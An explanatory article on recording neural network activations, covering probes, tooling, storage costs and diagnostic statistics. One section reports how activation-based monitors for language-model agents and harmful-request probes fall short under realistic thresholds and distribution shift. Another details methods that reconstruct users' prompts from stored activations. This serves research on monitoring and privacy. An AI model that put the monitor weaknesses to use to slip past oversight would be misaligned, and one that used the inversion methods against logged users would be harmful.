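# Recording neural network activations to diagnose model behaviour beyond accuracy

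## What is an activation, and what does an accuracy score leave out?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through several rounds of simple arithmetic. Each round produces a list of intermediate numbers, called activations, which the next round starts from. Engineers most often judge a network by its accuracy, the share of its final answers that are correct. Anyone with access to the running program can also save and analyse the activations, which can show how the network arrives at its answers and where it is likely to fail.

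Researchers were recording activations before modern deep learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case from 1991, in which Jeffrey Elman traced how the internal state of a small network changed as it processed a sentence word by word. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers built a large catalogue of the information that activations contain. Models' capabilities have grown faster than this kind of knowledge. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability gap" to mean the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

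### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a network classifies chest X-rays as pneumonia or healthy, and each scan is represented by two numbers. The first, x1, is the cloudiness of the lung on a scale from 0 to 1. The second, x2, is 1 if the scan shows a small metal marker in the corner and 0 if not. Only one hospital uses these markers, and it treats most of the pneumonia cases.

The network has a hidden layer of three units between the inputs and the output. All the units in a layer receive the same inputs, and each computes a single number, its activation. To do this, a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input, while the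 activations change from one input to the next.

Call this network A, and give it the following weights:

- h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + 0·x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(−2·x1 + 0·x2 + 1)
- h3 = ReLU(0·x1 + 1·x2 + 0)
- output = 1·h1 − 1·h2 + 0·h3

A positive output means pneumonia. For a scan with a cloudy lung and a marker, x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 1. The first unit computes 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The second computes −1.8 + 1 = −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0. The third gives 1. The output is 0.8 − 0 + 0 = 0.8, so the answer is pneumonia.

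"Activation" can mean one of these numbers, such as 0.8, or the whole vector for a layer, here (0.8, 0, 1). Much of the literature calls the vector a "representation". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the two words interchangeably. It calls a single value a "neuron" if it comes out of a non-linear function like ReLU, and a "unit" or "dimension" otherwise. Other writers also call ReLU outputs "units", as in the description of network A above.

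### Two networks with the same score

Network B has the same shape, with the roles of the two inputs exchanged:

- h1 = ReLU(0·x1 + 2·x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(0·x1 − 2·x2 + 1)
- h3 = ReLU(1·x1 + 0·x2 + 0)
- output = 1·h1 − 1·h2 + 0·h3

Validation accuracy is the share of correct answers on labelled examples held out from training. The first four scans below are the validation set.

| Scan | x1 (cloudiness) | x2 (marker) | Truth | A: hidden layer | A: output | B: hidden layer | B: output |
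| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | pneumonia | (0.8, 0, 1) | 0.8 | (1, 0, 0.9) | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | pneumonia | (0.6, 0, 1) | 0.6 | (1, 0, 0.8) | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | healthy | (0, 0.6, 0) | −0.6 | (0, 1, 0.2) | −1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | healthy | (0, 0.8, 0) | −0.8 | (0, 1, 0.1) | −1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | pneumonia | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.8 | (0, 1, 0.9) | −1 |

Both networks classify all four validation scans correctly and score 100%. The fifth scan comes from a sick patient at a hospital without markers. Network A still outputs "pneumonia", but Network B outputs "healthy" because its output depends only on the marker.

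The marker comes from a real failure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia successfully on scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and its predictions relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

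The same paper gives a cleaner demonstration using drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A three-layer network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but was reduced to random guessing when the positions changed. No test on images of the original kind can distinguish between at least three rules that fit them equally well, which use the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

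The change in positions and the fifth X-ray are both examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Accuracy on held-out data does not show whether a model will handle such a shift, because the held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples and contain the same coincidental patterns.

An accuracy score therefore doesn't show which cue a network relies on or which cases it gets wrong. Imagine a larger validation set of 1,000 scans. Twenty come from pneumonia patients without a marker, and in the other 980 the marker appears exactly when the patient has pneumonia. Network B gets only those 20 wrong and scores 98%. A network that makes 20 errors at random also scores 98%, but network B misses every pneumonia patient without a marker. Trained networks show milder versions of this. The convolutional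 networks in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), for example, matched in overall accuracy but disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions.

Accuracy is an average over labelled examples, so it also can't show whether a particular new input is unfamiliar. If a faulty scanner reports a cloudiness of 6 on a scale that should end at 1, Network A outputs 2·6 − 1 = 11, by far its strongest diagnosis of pneumonia. The output looks like high confidence, but the recording looks odd because h1 is now 11 and never rose above 0.8 on the validation scans.

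Finally, a network can carry information that never reaches its output. The third unit of network A holds the marker, and therefore the patient's hospital, although the answer would be the same without it. The third unit of network B holds the cloudiness of the lung, which is what the network should use.

The fifth scan exposes network B without any recordings, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend such tests on deliberately different data. But someone has to suspect the marker first and then find scans that separate it from the disease. The recordings contain a clue even without the fifth scan. Between scans 1 and 2, the cloudiness drops from 0.9 to 0.8, but the activations of network B's first two units don't change.

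### The same quantities in larger networks

Image networks are often convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, a filter, across the image and computes an activation at every position. The grid of activations from one filter is a channel. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has a stage with 256 channels of 28 by 28 positions, or 200,704 activations per image. Averaging each channel over its positions reduces these to 256 numbers.

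Language models are mostly transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of transformer layers then updates the vectors. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on one token at a time and resembles the small networks above. Both steps add their results to the token's vector and leave the rest of it in place. If x_l is the vector after layer l, then

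x_l = x_(l−1) + attention_l + feedforward_l

This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. The paper notes that what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, which makes the residual stream a natural place to record. After the last layer, another set of weights converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

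The language model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token, so saving the stream after every layer gives 131,072 numbers per token. In models of this type, attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens. Only the vector at the last token can therefore reflect the whole input, which is why researchers often record at that position.

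A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training. Running the same inputs through a series of checkpoints shows how the activations change as the network learns.

### The linear probe

A person can read the activations of three units by eye, but not those of 4,096. The usual tool for that many is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations alone. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a general tool for looking inside deep networks. Building one takes three steps.

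1. Run the network on many inputs, record the activation vector h at a chosen layer for each, and label each input 1 if it has the property and 0 if it does not.
2. Fit p = sigmoid(w·h + b). Here w is a list of weights, one per activation; w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products; and b is a constant. The function sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as a probability. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p comes out high for inputs with label 1 and low for the others. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.
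3. Test the probe on recordings that played no part in the fitting. With thousands of activations and few examples, a probe can match its training labels by chance.

Suppose we train a probe on network B's activations for the property "the lung is cloudy", with label 1 when x1 is above 0.5. The training scans must include cloudy lungs without markers and clear lungs with them, because otherwise the probe could do well by detecting the marker. Suitable values are w = (0, 0, 10) and b = −5. For scan 5, with activations (0, 1, 0.9), the probe gives sigmoid(9 − 5) = 0.98. For scan 3, it gives sigmoid(2 − 5) = 0.05. The probe is right on every scan, including the one that network B gets wrong.

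Alain and Bengio placed probes at many depths of ResNet-50 and trained each to predict which of 1,000 classes the object in an image belonged to. The error fell at almost every stage, from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last stage they probed. They also built a deliberately over-deep network, with 128 layers for recognising handwritten digits, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. This made the network trainable, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half, which the network's success in training did not reveal.

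A probe's score means little without something to compare it with. In another of Alain and Bengio's digit networks, the random weights from before training cut probe error from 8% to 2%. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the remedies. One is to probe a randomised copy of the network. Another, from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is to train a second probe on shuffled labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference tends to be large for linear probes and small for more complex ones. This is a good argument for linear probes, because a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations.

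### Scoring a detector

A probe produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Suppose a cloudiness probe that separates scans less cleanly than the one above gives three cloudy scans scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clear scans scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the three cloudy scans and one of the three clear ones. The true positive rate is the share of positive cases that the probe flags, here 2/3. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags, here 1/3. In this small sample, raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm and still catches the same two cloudy scans. Lowering it to 0.35 catches the third cloudy scan but keeps the false alarm.

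AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with a tie counting as one half, as *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) explains. For example, if three positives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and there are three negatives, there are nine pairs to compare. The first two positives score higher than all three negatives and the third scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

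A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly as an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for language-model agents, and one that combined activations with outwardly observable signals reached an AUROC of 0.957. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, that monitor caught only 64% of the cases it was meant to catch, short of the 80% target set in advance. Even a 5% rate is high in practice, since it means 500 false alarms per 10,000 harmless requests.

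Detectors are as vulnerable to distribution shift as the networks they monitor. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe trained to detect malicious requests from the activations of the language model Gemma-3-4b-it scored 99.6% on data like its training set but 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. A probe's held-out accuracy therefore has the same limitations as any other validation accuracy.

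### Present does not mean used

The cloudiness probe on network B never makes a mistake, but the network does not use the information the probe finds. The third unit has an output weight of 0, so changing its activation from 0.9 to 0 would not change the answer. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

Belinkov attributes the problem to the probing procedure. The network and the probe are trained separately, on different tasks, and the probe's score doesn't take the network's own predictions into account. Belinkov cites an experiment by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues in which every training example had the same value of a property, so knowing the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. To determine whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have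 to intervene on the activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines an image model that counts objects, in which probes could read the count from the objects' final-layer vectors even though those vectors had no causal influence on the model's answer.

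## How are activations recorded, and what does it cost?

Researchers usually run neural networks in PyTorch, a Python library for building networks from nested modules. In a transformer, each layer is a module, and so are the attention and feed-forward steps inside it. PyTorch passes each module's output to the next and soon reuses the memory, so most activations exist for a fraction of a second. To keep them, a researcher attaches a function called a forward hook to a module. PyTorch runs this function whenever the module produces its output, and the function can save a copy.

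### A recording, step by step

1. Choose the layer and the token position. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), Mishra, Sharma and Kumar tested whether irrelevant details change a language model's confidence in its answers to physics problems. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, which is the last point before the model starts to answer.
2. Attach the hook to the module whose output is wanted.
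3. Switch the network to evaluation mode. Some networks contain dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, or batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the other inputs in the batch. In training mode, the same input can therefore give different activations each time.
4. Run the inputs, and copy each activation tensor (an array of numbers) from the graphics processor, or GPU, to ordinary memory. GPU memory is scarce, and a long recording would fill it.
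5. Store the copy with an identifier for the input, the exact version of the model, the layer and the position. Activations from two versions of a model aren't interchangeable, and nothing in the numbers themselves reveals which version produced them.
6. Remove the hook. If it stays, the next experiment will add its activations to the old recording.

The sketch below does this for a Llama-style model from Hugging Face Transformers, a library of ready-made models. Python counts from 0, so `layers[15]` is the sixteenth layer.

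```python
import torch

vectors, ids = [], []

def save_last_token(module, inputs, output):
    stream = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    vectors.append(stream[:, -1, :].detach().to("cpu", copy=True))

model.eval()
handle = model.model.layers[15].register_forward_hook(save_last_token)
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        for prompt_id, text in prompts:
            model(**tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt").to(model.device))
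            ids.append(prompt_id)
finally:
    handle.remove()

torch.save({"model": "name and version", "layer": 15,
            "position": "last prompt token",
            "ids": ids, "vectors": torch.cat(vectors)}, "recording.pt")
```

The `finally` block removes the hook even if the run crashes. The sketch processes one prompt at a time because batches need padding, and if the tokenizer pads shorter prompts on the right, their position −1 holds a padding token.

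The function must also return nothing, because PyTorch replaces a module's output with any value a forward hook returns. Researchers use hooks to change networks on purpose, too. An example in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, uses a hook to set three activations in Llama-3.1-8B to 10, which makes the model complete a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth".

### How much space a recording takes

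The 32-layer language model described earlier has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Models commonly use 2 bytes per number, so saving the stream after every layer takes

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token,

or about 262 GB per million tokens. The text itself would take about 4 MB, at roughly four characters per token.

The size of the recorded activations is proportional to the number of tokens, the width of the residual stream, the number of layers and the number of places recorded in each layer. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, where a single text of 1,500 tokens takes 1.97 GB, or 5.9 GB with the attention and feed-forward outputs included.

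Most projects therefore keep only part of this data. The table shows the options for a million tokens, split into 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each.

| What to keep | Size | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 32 layers, all tokens | 262 GB | Nothing from the residual stream |
| Every tenth token | 26 GB | Anything that happens only on the tokens in between |
| One layer | 8.2 GB | Information that is clear only at other layers |
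| The last token of each text | 262 MB | How the activations developed earlier in the text |
| The mean over each text's tokens | 262 MB | The order of events, and brief signals |
| A running mean and variance per activation | 1 MB | Individual inputs, and relations between activations |

The choice of layer matters more for some questions than for others. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe at each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict which problems would shift the model's confidence. The probes improved after layer 14 and peaked at layer 18 with an AUROC of 0.760, so recording only an early layer would have missed most of the signal. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) trained probes on five layers of the small language model GPT-2 to detect toxic comments. Layers 3 to 11 differed by only about 0.015 in AUROC, too little to rank them on 300 test comments. A sensible plan is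 to record every layer for a small sample, then only the best layer for the rest.

Keeping one token per prompt saves the most space while still recording each input separately. The 620 prompts of Mishra and colleagues would need only about 124 MB for all 28 layers. But a recording that stops at the end of the prompt doesn't capture how the model works out its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary models on the same problems. On programming problems, the path of the residual stream during the written solution varied with difficulty in the reasoning models but hardly at all in the ordinary ones. Probes on the last prompt token did not show this contrast. The archive of recordings that did show it takes up about 3 TB, even though it covers only five layers per model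 and a sample of the tokens (every tenth in the main analyses).

Pooling combines the vectors of many tokens into one, usually by averaging. If an activation is 50 on one token and 0 on the other 999, its mean is 0.05, which is easy to overlook. Taking the maximum preserves the 50, but not where it occurred or how often.

Summaries over tokens can also depend on the length of the text. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how direct each path was by dividing the distance between its first and last vectors by the length of the whole path. Length alone tends to lower this score, and harder problems lead to longer solutions, so in the raw numbers harder problems seemed to produce less direct paths. Correcting for length reversed the relationship in all three subjects tested (programming, mathematics and logic). This correction is possible only if the token counts are saved with the scores.

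Running statistics need no stored vectors at all. After the nth value x of an activation, the program updates the mean with

new mean = old mean + (x − old mean) / n

and updates the variance in a similar way. Two 4-byte numbers for each of the 131,072 activations take about 1 MB, however many tokens the program processes. This is enough to find units that are almost always near zero, but not to train a probe later. Tracking how every pair of activations within a layer varies together is possible, but raises the total to about 2.1 GB for the 32 layers.

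The timing of the analysis also affects speed. Desai and colleagues wanted to convert the vectors from every layer into scores over the model's vocabulary. An existing method that reran layers during generation ran at 0.6 tokens per second on Llama-3.1-8B. Copying the vectors during one normal run and converting them afterwards gave 20 to 25 tokens per second on the same four GPUs.

### Tracing each row to its request

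In the sketch above, we control which prompt the model is processing. A company that serves a model to many users lacks that control because its serving engine, such as vLLM, combines requests to keep the GPU busy. Khatri describes how this complicates recording. At each step, the engine stacks tokens from many requests into one table with a row per token. The tokens come from new prompts, pieces of long prompts that the engine has split up, and answers in progress. Requests join and leave at any step, so a request's row number keeps changing.

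Suppose the engine handles three requests in one step, counting rows and positions from 0:

| Request | Tokens already processed | Tokens in this step | Rows | Positions in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, a new prompt of 3 tokens | 0 | 3 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| B, a prompt of 10 tokens with its answer under way | 14 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| C, a long prompt in pieces | 512 | 4 | 4–7 | 512–515 |

Request B's prompt occupies positions 0 to 9, so position 14 belongs to its answer. In the next step, request A takes up only one row, for the first token of its answer, so B moves up to row 1. Row 3 now holds position 517 of request C. A hook that always copied row 3 would mix activations from two users' texts.

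The remedy is to read the engine's schedule at every step. The schedule lists the requests in row order and gives, for each request, the number of tokens already processed and the number in the current step. Khatri's software, also called Undercurrent, adds up these counts to find the request and position of each row. It raises an error if the schedule contains an unknown request.

Large models are harder to record because they are spread over several GPUs. If each GPU holds different layers, a full recording has to combine output from all of them. If the GPUs split each layer, each one holds only part of some activations but may hold a complete copy of the residual stream. Recording code that doesn't handle these cases can save partial vectors or duplicates.

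### Tools and their overheads

Several tools handle these details. TransformerLens provides its own versions of many transformers, with named points for hooks. NNsight works with any PyTorch network and lets a researcher write an experiment as ordinary code, which it inserts into the model's computation. NDIF is a shared service that runs NNsight experiments on large models it has already loaded, so the researcher doesn't need a large GPU. These three are for research, where one person controls the inputs.

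vLLM-Lens, DMI-Lib and Undercurrent work inside vLLM, and the last two also support Hugging Face Transformers. vLLM-Lens records and modifies the residual stream, and its developers have run it on models with up to a trillion parameters. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, present DMI-Lib, which can record almost any tensor. Undercurrent runs probes on a model while it generates text, and can stop a request if a probe raises an alarm.

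| Tool | Reported speed | Test conditions | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransformerLens | 0.33 s for one experiment; 21 s to load the model | Llama-3.1-8B, measured by NNsight's developers | Transformers only |
| NNsight | 0.34 s for the same experiment; 6 s to load | Same test | Much slower than the newest tools when it records many activations |
| NDIF | Faster than a local run from about 3 billion parameters | Models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters | Only the models it hosts |
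| vLLM-Lens | About 20% slower than plain vLLM | 1,000 answers from a 30-billion-parameter model, one layer | Residual stream only |
| DMI-Lib | 0.4% to 6.8% overhead in offline batches; about 6% in live serving | Three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters | The link between GPU and main memory can overload |
| Undercurrent | No overhead distinguishable from normal variation | GPT-2 on a laptop processor; no GPU speed test | Its vLLM version is experimental |

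These benchmarks come from the tools' own developers, and each suits the tool it describes. The results also depend heavily on the task. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a single experiment on 32 short examples, and TransformerLens and NNsight took about the same time. The developers of vLLM-Lens timed 1,000 complete answers and found it 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, 11 times as fast as the current NNsight for vLLM and 8 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers with ordinary hooks. Much of that gap comes from vLLM itself, which generates text far faster than the research libraries. The developers also acknowledge tuning vLLM-Lens on the cluster they used for the test, and that a version of NNsight then in development was equally fast on one GPU.

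IBM says that *vLLM.hook*, its plug-in for vLLM, adds only a short delay when it saves activations for just the last token, and that this delay doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Yu and colleagues, who have a competing tool, tested the plug-in at one request per second while saving every layer's residual stream for all tokens, and the first token took 10 to 15 times as long as normal to arrive. Both reports may well be right, since the second test saved far more data. Anyone choosing a tool should time it on their own model, with the layers and tokens they need.

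Ordinary hooks are slow because the model waits while the hook copies data to main memory, and because hooks run Python code, which fast engines avoid during generation. These engines record a fixed sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and replay it for each token, which is impossible if a Python function has to run partway through. DMI-Lib replaces the hook with a GPU operation that becomes part of the graph. The operation copies the tensor into a buffer on the GPU, and a separate process empties the buffer while the model keeps running. In a test by Yu and colleagues with seven recording points per layer, ordinary PyTorch hooks added 34% to 60% to the running time, NNsight added 54% to 71%, and DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8%.

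The link between GPU and main memory limits how much data any design can move. Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded this link by recording at 325 points, including the large attention patterns, while the model processed prompts. DMI-Lib then increased the running time by 575% to 726%. Users can reduce this overhead by recording at fewer points or skipping some requests. Skipping requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56% in one test, but the requests that remain may not be typical. For example, one of DMI-Lib's rules drops the requests that arrived most recently, so a recording made during busy periods will contain fewer of them.

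### Errors that give no warning

A recording can have the right shape and plausible values but contain the wrong quantity. Khatri gives an example involving Llama. In the Hugging Face version, a layer outputs the residual stream. In vLLM, which fuses steps to speed up the calculation, a layer leaves its last addition for the next layer to perform together with another operation. Each layer therefore outputs two tensors, the feed-forward (MLP) result and the stream it still has to be added to. The sketch above takes the first tensor, so in vLLM it would save the MLP output instead of the residual stream.

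Suppose the stream is (5, −2) and the MLP result is (0.3, 0.1). The correct recording is their sum, (5.3, −1.9), but the hook saves only (0.3, 0.1). This vector has the expected length, so a probe will accept it without raising an error. Adding the two tensors inside the hook fixes this, but it has to happen immediately because vLLM soon overwrites both.

Many studies use attention patterns, which show how strongly each token draws on every earlier one. But fused methods such as FlashAttention calculate attention in small blocks and never store the whole pattern, so a hook cannot copy it. Yu and colleagues switched to a slower method to record patterns from the small model Qwen3-0.6B, which means their recording comes from a slightly different program from the one that users run. The patterns also take up a lot of space. With 28 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, the patterns for a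 single text of 1,000 tokens contain 448 million numbers.

A hook can change the output slightly even if it returns nothing. A fused calculation can keep intermediate results at 32-bit precision, but a hook in the middle forces the GPU to write them to memory, often rounded to 16 bits. Yu and colleagues compared the outputs of Qwen3-0.6B with and without hooks. Most hook placements left the output identical to the last bit. Hooks on the queries and keys, two sets of vectors from which the model calculates attention, changed the output at 16-bit precision but not at 32-bit.

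Hooks can also fail to run. Khatri notes that replaying a CUDA graph bypasses Python hooks, so Undercurrent has to turn CUDA graphs off in vLLM. Records can also go missing when analysis is slower than generation. When Khatri attached a deliberately slow probe to GPT-2, each run dropped about half of the 1,008 activations unless the model was made to wait, which halved its speed. Undercurrent counts these losses, but a homemade recorder may not.

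### Checks worth running first

A few cheap tests on a handful of prompts catch most of these errors.

1. Count the records. The number should equal the number of inputs times the layers and positions chosen. A shortfall points to hooks that did not run or to dropped data, and a surplus to a hook left over from an earlier run.
2. Compare the model's output with and without the hooks, using the same prompts and no random sampling. Any difference shows that the hooks affect the model.
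3. Record the same prompt twice. Large differences suggest that the network is still in training mode. Mishra and colleagues checked that their recordings were repeatable for each model before they began their experiments.
4. Record a prompt alone and then in a batch with others. The vectors should agree apart from small rounding differences. If they don't, the recorder is probably mixing up rows or saving padding.
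5. Check the arithmetic of the residual stream. The difference between the stream before and after a layer should equal the sum of that layer's attention and feed-forward outputs. After the last layer, applying the model's final normalisation and output weights to the recorded vector should reproduce its scores for the next token.
6. Compare two independent implementations. Before releasing Undercurrent, Khatri ran tiny models with random weights in both Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM. The recorded streams had to agree for every token to within 0.1%. Saving the MLP output by mistake would produce an error of around 100%.

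The fifth check assumes the standard transformer layout described earlier, so other designs, such as state-space models, need their own version.

### Activation logs contain the prompts

An activation log is not anonymous, even though it contains only numbers, because a vector in it can identify the prompt that produced it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in standard transformer language models, two different prompts almost never produce the same vector at the last token. The exceptions require specific weights that random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of reaching. The paper also reports comparisons of about 5 billion pairs of prompts on real models, and no pair shared the same vector.

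Nikolaou and colleagues then recovered the prompts. Their method needs the model's weights and the recorded vectors for every position at one layer. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so an attacker can run candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the recorded vector. Knowing the first token, the attacker can find the second in the same way, and so on. Gradients guide the search, so on Llama-3.1-8B it tried only about 270 of the 128,000 possible tokens at each position. The method recovered every token of 100 GPT-2 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It also recovered every token of 50 shorter prompts from compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

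Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a related but much slower method on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly from the last layer. When the recovered text contained an error, the mismatch between its vectors and the recorded ones was about ten orders of magnitude larger than when the text was correct. An attacker could use this difference to tell which texts were correct without seeing the originals.

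These exact recoveries involve short prompts, but long prompts can also be mostly reconstructed. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Dong, Meng and colleagues reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scoring 86.9 out of 100 on a measure of how many tokens matched. An attacker without the weights can train a separate model to translate activations back into text, which scored 81.6 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens. They also tested four defences, including lower precision and added noise. None stopped this second attack unless it was strong enough to make the model less useful. They name outside safety auditors as one group who might receive such recordings and misuse them.

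Smaller recordings expose less, but they can still expose a lot. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that even the last token's vector identifies the whole prompt, although they leave finding an efficient way to recover the prompt to future work. Averaging the vectors doesn't guarantee privacy either. Słowikowski and Majewski cite earlier attacks that reconstructed text from a single pooled vector. Logs of output probabilities carry a similar risk. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, recovered hidden prompts from a model's next-token probabilities alone, and in one test raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%.

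Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that stored activations should fall under the same data-protection rules as the prompts, which means the same access controls and retention limits. Deleting the prompt text from a log achieves little if the full activations remain, so when a user asks for a prompt to be deleted, its activations must be deleted too. The need to find them is another reason to store an input identifier with every vector. Undercurrent avoids much of the problem by logging only the probe's results and the shape and number format of each tensor. Khatri also recommends telling users what is monitored and keeping the records only as long as necessary.

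## What do simple activation statistics reveal about a faulty network?

Simple statistics, like a layer's average activation, can reveal problems in how a network computes or learns, such as units that have stopped responding. They require no labels or probe, and usually no stored vectors. They would not reveal that network B, the X-ray classifier, relies on the metal marker, because all three of its hidden units work normally.

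### What each statistic points to

| Statistic for one layer | Warning sign | Likely fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Far from zero compared with the spread of the activations | The next layer gets lopsided inputs, and its units may stop responding |
| Variance | Shrinks or grows steadily from layer to layer | The starting weights are too small or too large |
| Share of zeros | The same units output 0 for every input | Dead ReLU units, which no longer learn |
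| Share of saturated units | Many activations sit at the limits of their range | Earlier layers receive almost no training signal |
| Effective rank | Falls during training, or is far below the number of units | Many units carry the same information |

ReLU units are supposed to output 0 for some inputs, so a layer can produce many zeros and still work properly. Over the five scans in the earlier table, 8 of network A's 15 hidden activations are 0, but every unit is active on at least two scans. The zeros are a problem only if they always come from the same units, so the log should include a count of zeros for each unit as well as for the layer.

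A useful statistic is the firing rate, the share of inputs for which a ReLU unit is on. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) points out that both extremes are bad. A unit with a rate near 0% is dead or close to it, while one with a rate near 100% almost never uses the cut-off at zero, so it mostly just passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. The third unit of network B is an example, since it copies the cloudiness of every scan.

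Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the activations vary in. To calculate it, arrange the recording as a table with one row per input and one column per unit. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds a set of perpendicular directions and a strength for each, called a singular value. Divide each singular value by their total to get shares p, and then compute

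effective rank = exp(−Σ p·ln p).

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one is nine times the other, the effective rank is only about 1.4, because one direction dominates. Researchers define effective rank in several ways, so values from different papers are often not comparable.

### Saturation

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, used activation statistics to find out why deep networks were hard to train. They trained image classifiers with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units, and recorded the activations for the same 300 test images at different points in training. Some of these networks used the sigmoid function. A sigmoid unit is saturated when its output is close to 0 or 1, where the function is almost flat.

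In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the activations of the last hidden layer fell to almost 0 very early in training. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the error. Gradients travel backwards from the output, and a sigmoid unit with activation s multiplies them by its slope, s(1 − s). The slope is 0.25 when s is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when s is 0.01. The layers below therefore learned very slowly until the last hidden layer began to recover, around epoch 100 (an epoch is usually one pass through the training data). In a network with five hidden layers, the last one never recovered. The recorded activations showed which layer was responsible, whereas an error curve would have shown only that learning had stalled.

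Glorot and Bengio suggest that the last hidden layer is of little use at first, because the layers below it still have random weights. Training reduces its influence by pushing its activations towards 0, which for a sigmoid is a flat region. The tanh function runs from −1 to 1 and is steepest at 0, so this does not cause saturation in tanh networks. Their hidden layers instead saturated one after another, starting with the first, and Glorot and Bengio could not explain why.

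They also examined how variance changes with depth. The usual starting weights had a variance of 1/(3n), where n is the number of inputs to a unit. While units respond roughly linearly, each layer multiplies the variance of its inputs by n times the variance of the weights, a product of 1/3. After five layers, 1/243 of the original variance remains. Their remedy, still common, gives the weights a variance of 2/(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the widths of the layers on either side. If the layers have equal width, the multiplier becomes 1 and the variance stays the same.

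### Dead and dormant units

ReLU units don't saturate at the top, but they can die. If a unit's weighted sum is negative for every input, its output and gradient are always 0, so its weights stop changing. It can recover only if earlier layers start sending it different inputs.

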